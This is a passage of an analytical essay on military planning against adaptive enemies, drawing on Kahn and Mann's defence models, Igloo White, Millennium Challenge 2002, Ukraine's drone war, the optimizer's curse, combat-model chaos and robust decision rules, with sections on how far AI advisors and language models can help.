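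Up to this point, the analysts had chosen the enemy's forces themselves. But it probably takes longer to build defences than to buy bombers, so the enemy can look at the defences before deciding what to buy. This makes one result in the table look silly. The best plan against the large attack spends everything on shelters, which leaves the enemy's bombers with no defences to get past and no need for escorts. A sensible enemy would then buy fewer planes and more bombs, and the defender would need at least some guns and missiles. The enemy's reply is still inside the model, which included planes and bombs from the start.

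Kahn and Mann then gave the enemy an air-to-ground missile that bombers can launch from beyond the reach of the local defences, which wastes the $30 million that the compromise plan spends on those defences. Survival falls from 66 to 48 per cent against the small attack, from 38 to 23 per cent against the medium one and from 24 to 16 per cent against the large one. These losses of 8 to 18 percentage points are larger than the gain of about four points from searching for the best split.

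In a footnote, they imagine the reader objecting that they broke their promise to stick to a definite model. They reply that they did stick to it, and want to show that "it may be disastrous when the enemy doesn't."

The defender could give up on local defences, or buy longer-range ones that force the enemy to launch from farther away, where its aim is worse. Kahn and Mann describe the second choice with a single factor, *m*. Pushing the enemy back makes each dollar of shelter worth *m* dollars against the missile. But longer-range defences cost more, so each dollar spent on them is worth only 1/*m* dollars against ordinary bombing. If *m* is 1.5, $90 million of shelters is worth $135 million against the missile, while $30 million of longer-range local defences is worth only $20 million against ordinary bombing.

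The defender sets *m* by choosing the range. If the enemy knows everything about the defences, the best choice makes the two attacks equally damaging. Kahn and Mann compare this to two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other picks. They stopped the analysis soon afterwards because local defences with a long enough range turn into area defences, and the model no longer made sense.

This redesign deals with the missile only because someone had already thought of it. For the next surprise, Kahn and Mann could only advise analysts to ask how an enemy would get around the recommended system, and to assume the enemy can do anything that physics, engineering and economics allow. They complained that too many studies were "designed against a specific enemy tactic rather than against the enemy himself."

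They also thought defenders often ignore moves that would have been easy to list. They describe a town in a swamp with a fort on its only road. When someone builds a second road, the fort becomes almost useless by itself, but it looks as strong as ever and people go on trusting it.

### The sensor barrier in Laos

By 1966, Robert McNamara had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam. A group of university scientists known as the Jasons proposed instead to attack the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of jungle roads through Laos that carried troops and supplies to the South. Aircraft would drop sensors beside the roads, and other aircraft would bomb whatever the sensors detected. The Air Force ran the resulting system, Igloo White, from late 1967 to the end of 1972. It cost about $2 billion to set up.

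Some of the roughly 20,000 sensors picked up engine noise and others picked up ground vibrations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand that had two of the most powerful computers then available. The computers stored maps of the known roads and the position of each sensor, so analysts could work out how fast a convoy was moving and where it would be when the bombers arrived.

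The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Its claims for four dry seasons totaled 46,000, according to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history.

Nobody ever confirmed a number close to the roughly 20,000 trucks claimed that season. In the spring of 1971, the centre's analysts estimated that about 3,400 trucks were working the trail in Laos at any one time, so the claims implied that American aircraft had hit the entire fleet six times in one season. Gunship crews, who made about 60 per cent of the claims, tried to film their attacks. Photo interpreters could verify at most half of the hits these crews reported, and not every hit destroyed a truck. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency took a flat 75 per cent off the pilots' claims, which would leave about 5,000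 trucks for the season.

Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that that discount was arbitrary. It also cites Air Force historian Eduard Mark, who found that the number of trucks the Air Force claimed to have destroyed roughly matched the number North Vietnam imported. But the imports are weak evidence of losses. North Vietnam bought fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, and Nalty thinks the bigger orders of 1971 were more likely for the offensive it was planning for 1972.

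Estimates of how much cargo got through varied even more. For 1970–71, the Air Force first reported that only about 12 per cent of the 60,000 tons entering Laos had not been destroyed or used along the way. General William Momyer, who had commanded the air force that did the bombing, later thought about a quarter had reached the troops in the South. Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the Pentagon, believed that more than two-thirds of what started down the trail arrived.

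The North Vietnamese responded by building a mile or two of new road a day, hanging potted plants from canopies over the old roads, and sending convoys out in the late afternoon, after the day patrols had left and before the gunships came. They also hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool sensors that detected people by smell, and may have played recordings of truck noise to fool acoustic sensors.

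They also moved supplies without trucks, which a count of destroyed trucks couldn't measure. Engineers channelled rivers with stone and bamboo dams and floated sealed drums of fuel downstream. In the summer of 1970, American pilots reported destroying 54 of the 140 dams on one stretch of river, but the engineers had repaired all of them by November. When the Americans laid magnetic mines on the riverbed, the North Vietnamese wrapped chains around logs and floated them ahead of the drums to set off the mines.

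In March 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, some of which had come down the trail undetected. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, concluded that the sensors had worked, but that the Americans had wrongly assumed they covered the road network. Much of the equipment had probably come by roads the Americans didn't know about. An intelligence officer told Congress that the sensors had picked up unusual traffic. But the traffic did not show that North Vietnam was about to send four divisions across the border instead of infiltrating small groups as before.

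Some of this was due to practical limits. Sturdevant thought that far more sensors, with better scouting, could have detected the build-up, but at a prohibitive cost. Most of the countermeasures were also easy to imagine, and the Jasons had expected the enemy to look for some. But the Americans had no way to find out which countermeasures were working, and the rising truck count made it easier to ignore the question.

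### Millennium Challenge 2002

The organizers of a war game can decide what happens when a player makes a move the plan left out. Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million exercise that US Joint Forces Command ran over three weeks in July and August of that year, with about 13,500 participants. The American side, Blue, tested new methods that relied on gathering and sharing information quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, an invented enemy in the Persian Gulf.

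According to Van Riper, Blue sent an ultimatum, and he decided not to wait for the attack. Blue could intercept radio and telephone messages, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier and launched aircraft with signal lights. Red then fired more missiles at once than the fleet's defences could stop, and also attacked with small boats. Blue lost 16 to 19 ships, depending on the account, including an aircraft carrier.

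The organizers refloated the fleet and continued. Van Riper said they then told Red to leave its air-defence radars where Blue could destroy them and forbade it to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. He gave up command partway through and complained that the organizers had fixed the result.

General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, rejected this. The exercise had to test a long list of new concepts, and thousands of real troops were waiting to take part on a fixed schedule. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that reviving Blue made more sense than leaving it idle for the remaining two weeks. But the command conceded in its own report, which became public years later, that the controllers had restricted Red to the point where the outcome was scripted.

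Restarting the game was a reasonable way to use the remaining time, but it made Blue's later victory very poor evidence that its methods would work against a free opponent. The sinking of the fleet is also limited evidence about a real war, because the simulation's rules determined how many missiles got through. Van Riper's use of couriers is more convincing. Blue's methods depended on intercepting messages, and an enemy could thwart this by sending couriers, as armies did long before radio.

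### How long an advantage lasts in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides rough figures for how quickly a new weapon becomes less effective. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that about 70 per cent of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent did six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. He estimated that a new weapon in Ukraine stays at its most effective for about two weeks. In May 2024, the *Washington Post* reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments that showed a similar drop in Excalibur's success rate, to below 10 per cent, but over several months of 2023 rather than six weeks.

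Small attack drones have gone through several rounds of this. Both sides jammed the radio links that controlled them, so operators changed frequencies, and the other side then jammed the new ones. In 2024, Russia began using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Troops responded by hanging nets over roads and carrying shotguns.

A weapon that the enemy has learned to counter can still be very useful. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organization, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, but that drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. The drones are cheap enough for Ukraine to keep using them even though most fail.

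Some advantages have lasted much longer than weeks. Ukrainian missiles and naval drones drove Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of the western Black Sea in 2023, and two years later Russia still hadn't regained control there. Estimates of two or six weeks come from contests between guidance and jamming, where a new antenna or software update may be enough to end an advantage, but a navy can't redesign its ships that quickly.

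### Luttwak's paradox and Betts's reply

In *Strategy: The Logic of War and Peace* (1987), the strategist Edward Luttwak argued that this pattern comes from the nature of conflict. The more effective a weapon is, the more reason the enemy has to study it, so the enemy will put the most effort into countering whatever is doing the most damage. Luttwak concluded that highly specialized weapons, which tend to look best in a cost comparison, are often the easiest to counter because the enemy has to defeat only one principle.

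In the Second World War, the RAF fitted bombers with a radar called Monica to warn crews of fighters behind them. The Germans built a receiver that let their fighters find the bombers by homing in on Monica's signal. The British found out in July 1944, when a German night fighter landed in England by mistake, and they removed the sets. An analyst comparing warning radars only by range and reliability would have missed this danger.

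Luttwak's argument gives a planner good reason to expect a reply, but the planner can't use it to predict when the reply will come or how much it will matter. To reply, the enemy has to survive, notice what is hurting it and have the means to respond. Iraq had little time to respond in 1991, when the coalition drove it out of Kuwait in about six weeks. The argument is also hard to test, since anyone can describe a lasting success as one the enemy has not undone yet.

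If successes tend to undo themselves, planning may seem pointless. "Is Strategy an Illusion?" (2000), by the political scientist Richard Betts, takes up this worry and reviews ten objections to the idea that governments can use force to get the results they want. One is that people judge strategies by their results, and so mistake luck for skill. Another is that war is too complex and too full of reactions for results to follow from plans.

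Betts accepts much of this but replies that such unpredictability is common in war, though not universal. If it were universal, no plan would be better than any other, and nobody could justify killing people to carry one out. He concludes that good strategy is difficult and risky, and that governments should keep their plans simple and be more reluctant to fight. Part of the case for simplicity is that, as with Hitch's ten guesses, every extra step that has to work lowers a plan's chance of success.

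I find no conflict between Betts's answer and the inequality above.

 A guarantee can fail against an unlisted move and still be worth having, because enemies often do use the moves on the list.

### Whether AI can find the missing moves

An AI advisor could draw up a much longer list of enemy moves than a human staff could. Today's models would very likely list a stand-off missile, a courier or a jammer. They could also invent moves for the side they advise. This could matter more than faster arithmetic, because Wohlstetter wrote that inventing new operations, organizations or equipment had been crucial in the most successful studies.

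The record of AI in games is weaker support for this than it may seem. Libratus surprised poker players with its large bets, but the rules had always allowed them. The program that wins at Generals.io can't bribe its opponent or cut the power. A language model can suggest such actions, but someone then has to estimate their effects, and the estimates may be no better than the curves Kahn and Mann drew.

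A long list of threats can also add up to more than the enemy could afford. Kahn and Mann criticized analysts who assumed that the enemy could do everything. In one study the Soviet Union would spend most of its national product on aircraft, in another it would spend the same money on atomic energy, and in a third on air defence. An advisor that lists a thousand threats has to check that the enemy could afford all of them on one budget, or the commander will try to defend against an enemy that couldn't exist.

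The other hope is that AI will shorten the cycle of adaptation, but a side loses that gain if its enemy speeds up equally. Suppose one side fields a new drone every 12 weeks, and each works for 6 weeks before the enemy counters it. That side has an advantage half the time. If AI lets it field a new drone every 6 weeks, it always has an advantage. But if the enemy's AI then cuts the time needed for a counter to 3 weeks, the first side again has an advantage only half the time.

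When both sides have AI, their relative speed matters more than the speed of either, and the same is true of invention. New options for one side can only improve the outcome it can guarantee itself, while new options for its opponent can only worsen it, so the net effect could go either way. Equally good software needn't produce a draw, because one side may have better factories, or may have to build something that the other can see.

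Kahn and Mann's two-sided version of their example shows how much the order of moves can matter. Each side divides a fixed budget between attack and defence. Red strikes first, and Blue strikes back with what survives. If Red divides its budget first and Blue can see the division, Blue destroys about 65 per cent of Red's force. If Blue chooses first, it destroys only 50 per cent. Two sides with fast advisors would both want to choose second, which gives each a reason to hide its plans or delay its decision. Shelters and ships take years to build, so the side that depends on them often can't wait.

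Faster adaptation would also make past data less useful. If tactics change every few weeks, most battles in an advisor's records will involve tactics the enemy no longer uses.

No amount of computing can show that a list of enemy moves is complete, since some moves depend on inventions that nobody has made yet. This is a fairly strong candidate for a hard limit, but it may not explain many past failures. Bypasses, couriers and jamming were all familiar before they upset anyone's plans, so an advisor could have helped just by reminding its users of them.

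Planners can also get some protection without listing the attacker's possible moves. The owner of the two depots could spread the same fuel, worth 3 in total, evenly over ten sites. An attacker who can destroy only one site a night can then do at most 0.3 of damage a night, less than half of the old guarantee, whatever method it uses and even if there are no missiles. This still assumes that the attacker can't destroy more than one site a night, but it is often easier to estimate how many bombs an enemy has than to guess everything it might do with them.

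## Missing, false and planted information

A planner who has listed every move the enemy could make still has to find out which one the enemy is making. Before the invasion of 1972, the Americans couldn't tell this from their sensors in Laos.

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general whose book *On War* appeared in 1832, gave the classic account of this difficulty. Commanders have to act on reports that are often late, vague or wrong. They also face what Clausewitz called friction, small mishaps such as a lost messenger or a muddy road that add up until an army does less than planned. Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* quotes Clausewitz's remark that these mishaps are "the kind you can never really foresee". Clausewitz also agreed with Napoleon that the algebra of war would have been too hard even for Newton.

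### Four kinds of fog

People use "fog of war" for at least four different problems, and better sensors help with some much more than others.

| Problem | Example | What better sensors do |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts | Whether there are missiles in Cuba | Often solve it |
| Unknown probabilities | How likely an army is to collapse after one defeat | Help little, because there are few similar cases to count |
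| False reports | Pilots claim trucks that they missed | Help if they make different mistakes from the pilots |
| Deception aimed at the planner's method | The enemy builds dummy tanks where analysts count tanks | Help only if the enemy can't fool them too |

The Cuban missile crisis shows how much difference a sensor can make. For 38 days in 1962, the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba because officials disagreed about the danger. According to *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026), CIA analysts without photographs wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had put no offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. A flight on October 14 photographed the missiles.

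In 1973, Israel had plenty of evidence that Egypt was preparing to cross the Suez Canal. The head of Israeli military intelligence had most of the facts but misjudged how likely war was. He was certain that Egypt wouldn't risk one, so more photographs of Egyptian troops might not have changed his mind.

Sometimes planners don't even know what the probability depends on. *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* (Davis, 2010) separates uncertainty about the numbers in a model from uncertainty about its structure. A planner may know that an army breaks when its morale falls below some level but not know its current morale, which interviews with prisoners could help estimate. It is much harder to find out whether armies break this way at all.

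False reports are easier to handle when their errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel out. An enemy can prevent this by planting many reports that agree. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England and had double agents report on it. German analysts used the apparent positions of Allied divisions to guess where the Allies would land, and the invented divisions suggested Calais.

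A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much planted reports can matter. Suppose a landing is equally likely at two places, A and B, and each spy names the right one 70 per cent of the time. If the spies' errors are independent, each report that names A multiplies the odds on A by 0.7/0.3. Five such reports raise the odds to about 69 to 1, so an analyst can be nearly 99 per cent sure that the landing will be at A.

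Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy controls all the spies and has them name the wrong place. The probability that all five name A is:

- 0.9 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.151 if the landing is at A
- 0.9 × 0.3⁵ + 0.1 ≈ 0.102 if the landing is at B

The analyst should now be only about 60 per cent sure of A. If ten spies all name A, the figure drops to 20 per cent, because ten honest spies would almost never all agree. More reports of A from the same network therefore make A less likely, and an enemy who understands this will have a few of its agents name the right place. A photograph that the enemy can't fake would be better evidence than reports from another ten spies.

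Cheap sensors make deception harder because the enemy has to fool more of them at once. But AI makes some kinds of deception easier, and Brenner thinks mass-produced disinformation and deepfakes are making the problem worse overall.

### The optimizer's curse

Honest errors can also mislead a planner who uses estimates to choose between plans. Suppose a staff compares several plans, each of which would actually destroy 100 enemy vehicles. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 vehicles. The staff picks the plan with the highest estimate.

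| Plans compared | Average error of the top estimate (standard deviations) | Vehicles the staff expects to destroy | Vehicles it will destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 117 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 | 100 |

Even if the staff's estimates are unbiased before they are compared, a plan is more likely to rank first if its value was greatly overestimated, so the winner usually turns out worse than estimated. Two decision analysts at Duke University named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The problem gets worse as the list of plans gets longer, which matters for software that can write thousands of them.

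The optimizer's curse is weaker when some plans really are better than others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives results for three options whose true values are evenly spaced.

| Gap between neighbouring options (standard deviations) | Average disappointment (standard deviations) | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
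| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of one standard deviation because of an error in the simulation, so it underestimated the curse by more than half in that case.

If the estimates are all equally reliable, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best choice, and the staff only has to expect less from it. If some estimates are less reliable, the staff may also choose the wrong plan. Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, which means combining each estimate with what the staff believed beforehand. Let *m* be the average result of plans of this kind, τ the standard deviation of their true results, and σ the standard deviation of the error in an estimate *V*. If both are normally distributed, then:

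corrected estimate = m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The less reliable the estimate, the closer the correction moves it to the average. Suppose that *m* is 100 and τ is 10. The staff expects a familiar attack to destroy 110 vehicles, with σ = 5, and a novel one to destroy 120, with σ = 20. The corrected estimates are 108 for the familiar attack and 104 for the novel one, so the familiar attack is better.

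The correction depends on the staff's earlier beliefs, though. If τ is 40 instead of 10, the corrected estimates are about 110 and 116, and the novel attack has the higher one. A company that has run hundreds of similar projects can estimate *m*, τ and σ from its records, but an army planning a new kind of war has much less evidence to use.

The formula also doesn't account for an enemy who plants errors. If the enemy knows the staff will choose the plan with the highest estimate, it only needs to make one bad plan look very good, perhaps by hiding the guns along one road.

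A simpler remedy is to estimate the winner's value again, using data that played no part in the choice. The second estimate has no selection bias. This works well for things like advertisements, which a company can test on new customers. But a staff usually can't try out an attack before launching it, so its second estimate may have to come from the same combat model as the first.

### Why combat models are hard to trust

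A combat model is a set of equations or a computer program that works out how a battle would go. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) warned the Pentagon that many of its models were "built on a base of sand". Both had built and used such models, and they thought the Pentagon cared too much about faster computers and better displays and too little about whether the models were right.

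They gave examples of questions the models had failed to answer. In 1989 NATO wanted to know how many divisions it needed to cover its front, however small the opposing force became. Analysts gave answers ranging from 15 to 45 divisions and at first didn't mention that they disagreed. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts' models dealt almost entirely with American defence.

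Some models also underestimated the effect of surprise and fast manoeuvre, so officers who trained on them wrongly learned that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers. The historical record shows no relationship between the raw ratio of forces and who wins. Analysts can explain the outcomes better by adjusting the ratio for terrain, preparation and training, but they may not know some of those values until after the battle, so a model can be better at explaining past battles than at predicting future ones.

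Many modellers left out factors like leadership and determination because they couldn't measure them. Davis replies that leaving a factor out amounts to assuming it has no effect.

Much of this was a practical limit. Davis and Blumenthal thought that the Pentagon could improve the evidence behind the models by collecting more historical data and comparing rival models, although they expected this to be extremely hard. Organizations also often had little reason to try. One common test for a new model was whether it gave the same answers as the old one, but faster.

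In the same year, RAND's *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) reported a different problem in a simple model where two sides wear each other down and call in reinforcements when the battle reaches a certain state. Giving one side more forces sometimes made it lose. The model was chaotic, meaning tiny changes at the start could lead to very different results.

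The reinforcement rule causes this. One extra soldier can change when a side calls its reserves, which changes both sides' later losses and therefore when the other side calls its own.

Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, explored this model in about ten billion runs. If Blue starts with 900 troops, Red wins whenever it starts with about 2,800 or more. If Blue starts with 450, the winner switches many times as Red's starting force grows from 700 to 1,800. Vinyard drew 144 maps of how the results changed as two of the model's 18 parameters varied, and 78 of them contained such reversals.

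This is a serious problem for an optimizer, which might recommend a Red force of exactly the size that wins in the model, even though slightly larger and smaller forces both lose. The journal version, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), points out that many modellers claim to know only which of two options is better, not exactly what will happen, but reversals undermine that claim too.

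Adding chance to the model can reduce the reversals or make them worse. When Vinyard made the rates of loss random, his measure of the reversals fell about ten-thousandfold on average. Some other ways of adding chance made the reversals a hundred times worse. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, had also found that it matters a great deal where modellers put the randomness and how much they add.

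Vinyard repeats the RAND team's warning that the chaos may or may not reflect what happens in real battles. If they are chaotic, no one could predict the winner of a close battle from slightly inaccurate measurements, though a planner could still learn which side usually wins.

### What a bad model is good for

In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991), James Hodges, also at RAND, calls a model bad if it is grossly implausible, if data contradict it, or if there are no good data to test it with. By this standard, most combat models were bad. He thought they could still legitimately help people organize data, run a routine system, make certain arguments, come up with ideas, sell an idea and train staff.

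The Air Force used a program called DRIVE to schedule repairs. The program assumed that parts fail more predictably than they do, but early results suggested that it scheduled repairs as promised. Its users didn't need the assumption to be true because they could check whether the repairs got done.

A bad model can also support an argument when it is wrong in a known direction. One of Hodges's colleagues used a combat simulation called JANUS to test exotic new weapons. In JANUS the weapons always worked as advertised, so if one did badly there, it would probably do even worse in a real war. The Army could reject a weapon for failing in JANUS, but a pass didn't show that the weapon was worth buying.

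The same reasoning applies to an AI advisor's plans. If a plan is more likely to succeed in a simulation than against the real enemy, a staff can use the simulation to reject bad plans, but not to show that the remaining ones will work.

Hodges argued that "a bad model can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth." He jokingly compared using combat models to generate ideas with having his 15-year-old nephew fill in blank charts with made-up numbers. Analysts could then try to explain the numbers and might come up with something useful.

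### How language models handle gaps and contradictions

Language models can read reports and propose a plan without an explicit combat model, but they still have to deal with reports that are missing or wrong. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios. Each scenario is based on a real conflict since 1945, with large wars reduced to single engagements and identifying names removed.

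A plan could earn up to ten points: three for its choice of targets, three for how it allocated forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own troops. Three AI judges scored each plan, and the researchers averaged their scores and converted the average to a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers then deleted some of the sentences in each scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with full information, 0.84. Its score fell to 0.82 with 20 per cent of the sentences missing, 0.74 with 40 per cent missing and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. In another test, they replaced facts with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. With 40 per cent of the facts replaced, Claude's score fell to 0.48. Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

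When a lot of information was missing, the models rarely became more cautious or asked for clarification. If they still had troop numbers but no longer had details about terrain and civilians, they often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the others.

The difference between 0.74 and 0.48 suggests that much of the damage is avoidable. A model that recognized the conflicting reports and ignored them would be in roughly the same position as one missing 40 per cent of its information. The comparison is inexact because the two tests removed different text, but better training might recover a good part of the difference.

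The scores are less certain than they look. The three judges (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also among the models tested. Human experts checked AI verdicts in 27 scenarios, but only on whether plans broke the laws of war, not on tactics. Li and colleagues also give no scores for human officers, who might have done just as badly with the same reports. Some of the decline was probably unavoidable, since no one can reliably pick the right targets without the sentences that describe them.

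The scenarios were also scripted, whereas a real staff could send out a patrol, question a source or wait for another report. But the researchers picked at random which facts to replace, while a real enemy would choose the lies most likely to mislead the model. So the models could do either better or worse in a war than they did in the test.

### Whether war is too disorderly for AI

Lindsay (2023) argues that these weaknesses come from war itself. In his account, AI makes prediction easier, meaning the use of stored information to fill in what is missing. This makes good data more valuable, along with judgment about what to predict and what to do about it. Companies get both with the help of institutions, such as shared standards, enforceable contracts and an agreed aim. In war, the conditions that favour AI are often missing because there is no authority above the two sides, the enemy lies,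 and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for.

Lindsay tests this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed in 2017 for tasks that suit machine learning. The conditions include many past examples, clear feedback, no long chains of reasoning and a subject that doesn't change quickly. Lindsay thinks all eight are hard to meet in war, though tolerance for error is easier than the rest. He also notes that if AI speeds up war, the subject will change faster and AI will suit it less.

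Some of these conditions are out of date. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had in mind programs that learn from labelled examples, but language models can now follow long arguments and use a lot of background knowledge. The lack of clear feedback and the speed of change are still problems. Game-playing programs could practise in an exact copy of the game, but a military staff has only models like those that Davis and Blumenthal criticized.

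Lindsay also argues that the outbreak of a war is evidence that war is unpredictable. If both sides agreed about who would win, they could settle on terms close to the expected outcome and avoid the losses of war. But as he acknowledges, countries may also fight because they don't trust each other to keep an agreement. And if leaders misjudged the balance of forces, a better forecaster might have judged it correctly.

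His conclusion is narrower than his article's title suggests. He expects AI to do well in the most routine military work, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis.

Brenner, who used to head American counterintelligence policy, makes a related argument about why surprise attacks are hard to predict. Some of the obstacles he lists are practical, such as the difficulty of spying on North Korea. He thinks a more basic obstacle is that governments react to each other, so preparing for an attack can change whether it comes.

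Brenner also cites Handel's paradox. When an attack looks too risky for the enemy to try, the defender doesn't prepare for it, which makes it less risky. He says AI can take this paradox into account but can't eliminate it.

Brenner is probably right that AI won't eliminate surprise. But we can't infer from this how much better than people AI could get at predicting wars, and he accepts that even a few more hours or days of warning would be valuable. He also makes the stronger claim that the future can't be put into probabilities, which is easier to test because people can compare a forecaster's probabilities with what happens.

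### Forecasts that the enemy can read

Forecasting contests make this comparison on public questions, such as who will win an election, and AI systems now compete in some of them. A good record in such a contest is strong evidence that AI can put useful probabilities on human affairs. It is weaker evidence that AI could predict an enemy's plans, because in a contest someone has already decided which questions matter and written them clearly. According to Brenner, senior American officers in 1941 refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because such an attack seemed too improbable. A good forecaster might have given the attack a reasonable probability, but only if someone had asked. An AI advisor could help by proposing questions as well as answering them.

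The people a public forecast describes also usually have little reason to prove it wrong. An enemy often does, and this can make even an accurate forecast useless. In the example of the two fuel depots, if the attacker follows its best strategy and hits the large depot a third of the time, the defender loses 2/3 per raid on average whichever depot it guards. An AI system that predicted exactly these odds would be as accurate as possible, but it wouldn't help, because the defender could already keep its average loss to 2/3 without a forecast. So a contest that scores only accuracy can't show whether a forecast would be useful against an enemy.

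Skill at forecasting public questions should carry over better when the enemy can't see the forecast, can't react in time or has no reason to. An enemy can't easily change how many shells its factories will make next month, and a neutral country deciding whether to close a port may not care what anyone predicted. An enemy who has to move a large army by rail has far fewer choices than one who only has to pick a depot.

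Keeping forecasts secret would help too, though less if the enemy can ask a public version of the same model what it would expect.

Contest organizers could test how much this matters by letting the subjects of some questions read the forecasts and paying them to do something unexpected. They could then compare the AI systems' scores on those questions with their scores on ordinary ones.

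## Plans designed to work across many possible futures

A planner who can't predict the enemy can look for a plan that depends less on prediction. A robust plan does acceptably across many possible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. RAND's analysts were designing such plans by the early 1950s, soon after the Paxson study had picked a bomber for a single opening strike.

### Two plans and three futures

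Suppose a staff scores two plans in three possible futures.

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Plan Y | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The staff thinks Future 1 has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. The expected scores are:

- X: 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.3
- Y: 0.8 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.7

X has the higher expected score, but Y has the better worst case, with a lowest score of 5 compared with 1 for X. Y also has the lower maximum regret, 3 compared with 4. A plan's regret is how far its score falls short of the best plan's score in the future that actually happens. X's regrets in the three futures are 0, 4 and 4, and Y's are 3, 0 and 0.

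The staff can also ask how sure it would have to be of Future 1 to choose X. X leads by 3 in Future 1 and trails by 4 in both of the others, so if *p* is the probability of Future 1, X has the higher expected score only when 3*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 4/7 (about 57 per cent). The threshold is the same however the remaining probability is split between Futures 2 and 3. Judging whether *p* is above 57 per cent is easier than judging whether it is exactly 80 per cent.

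An odd weakness of comparing plans by maximum regret is that adding a plan the staff rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes a plan Z that scores 12 in Future 1 and 0 in the others. Z's maximum regret is 6, so the staff rejects it. But the best possible score in Future 1 is now 12, which raises Y's maximum regret to 5 and leaves X's at 4, so the staff would switch from Y to X.

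*Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (Wohlstetter, 1958) discusses a similar example from Hitch, which compares two bomber forces. One force destroys 100 targets if it keeps its overseas bases and 20 if it loses them. The other flies from the United States and destroys 50 either way. If the chance of keeping the bases is 90 per cent, the first force destroys an expected 92 targets and the second 50. Wohlstetter agreed with Hitch that both forces were bad. The first is unprepared for losing its bases, and the second gets no benefit if the bases are kept. He wanted analysts to spend less time choosing between such options and more time inventing a third.

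### The 1954 air base study

*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) shows what he had in mind. It compared ways of basing American bombers from 1956 to 1961. The Air Force expected to have about 1,600 B-47s, including the reconnaissance version. A B-47 could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Most of the planes would spend peacetime on 30 bases in the United States, at least 3,300 nautical miles from the main Soviet targets. When war began, nearly all the combat-ready ones would move overseas and fight from there.

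The team compared four alternatives:

- bases overseas, close to the Soviet Union
- bases overseas but farther back, for example in Labrador and Newfoundland
- bases in the United States, with tanker aircraft refuelling the bombers in the air
- bases in the United States, with the bombers landing overseas briefly to refuel

Distance alone favoured bases close to the enemy. A B-47 force that relied on tankers cost three times as much at 3,600 nautical miles as an unrefuelled force at 1,750, and ten times as much at 5,200. Refuelling on the ground instead added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a group of bombers.

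But bases close to the enemy are also easier to bomb. Soviet light bombers could reach a third of the planned overseas operating bases, and medium bombers could reach all of them. The team therefore estimated what each system would cost if it had to destroy the same set of Soviet industrial targets while Soviet aircraft attacked its bases. The table shows these costs over three years, in billions of dollars, excluding equipment the Air Force already had.

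| System | 30 Soviet bombs aimed at the bomber force | 120 bombs | 240 bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bases, refuelling on the ground overseas | 18.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 |
| Overseas bases close to the enemy | 28.4 | 42.5 | 59.8 |
| US bases, refuelling in the air | 36.0 | 41.8 | 59.6 |
| Bases in Labrador and Newfoundland | 50.5 | 73.6 | not given |

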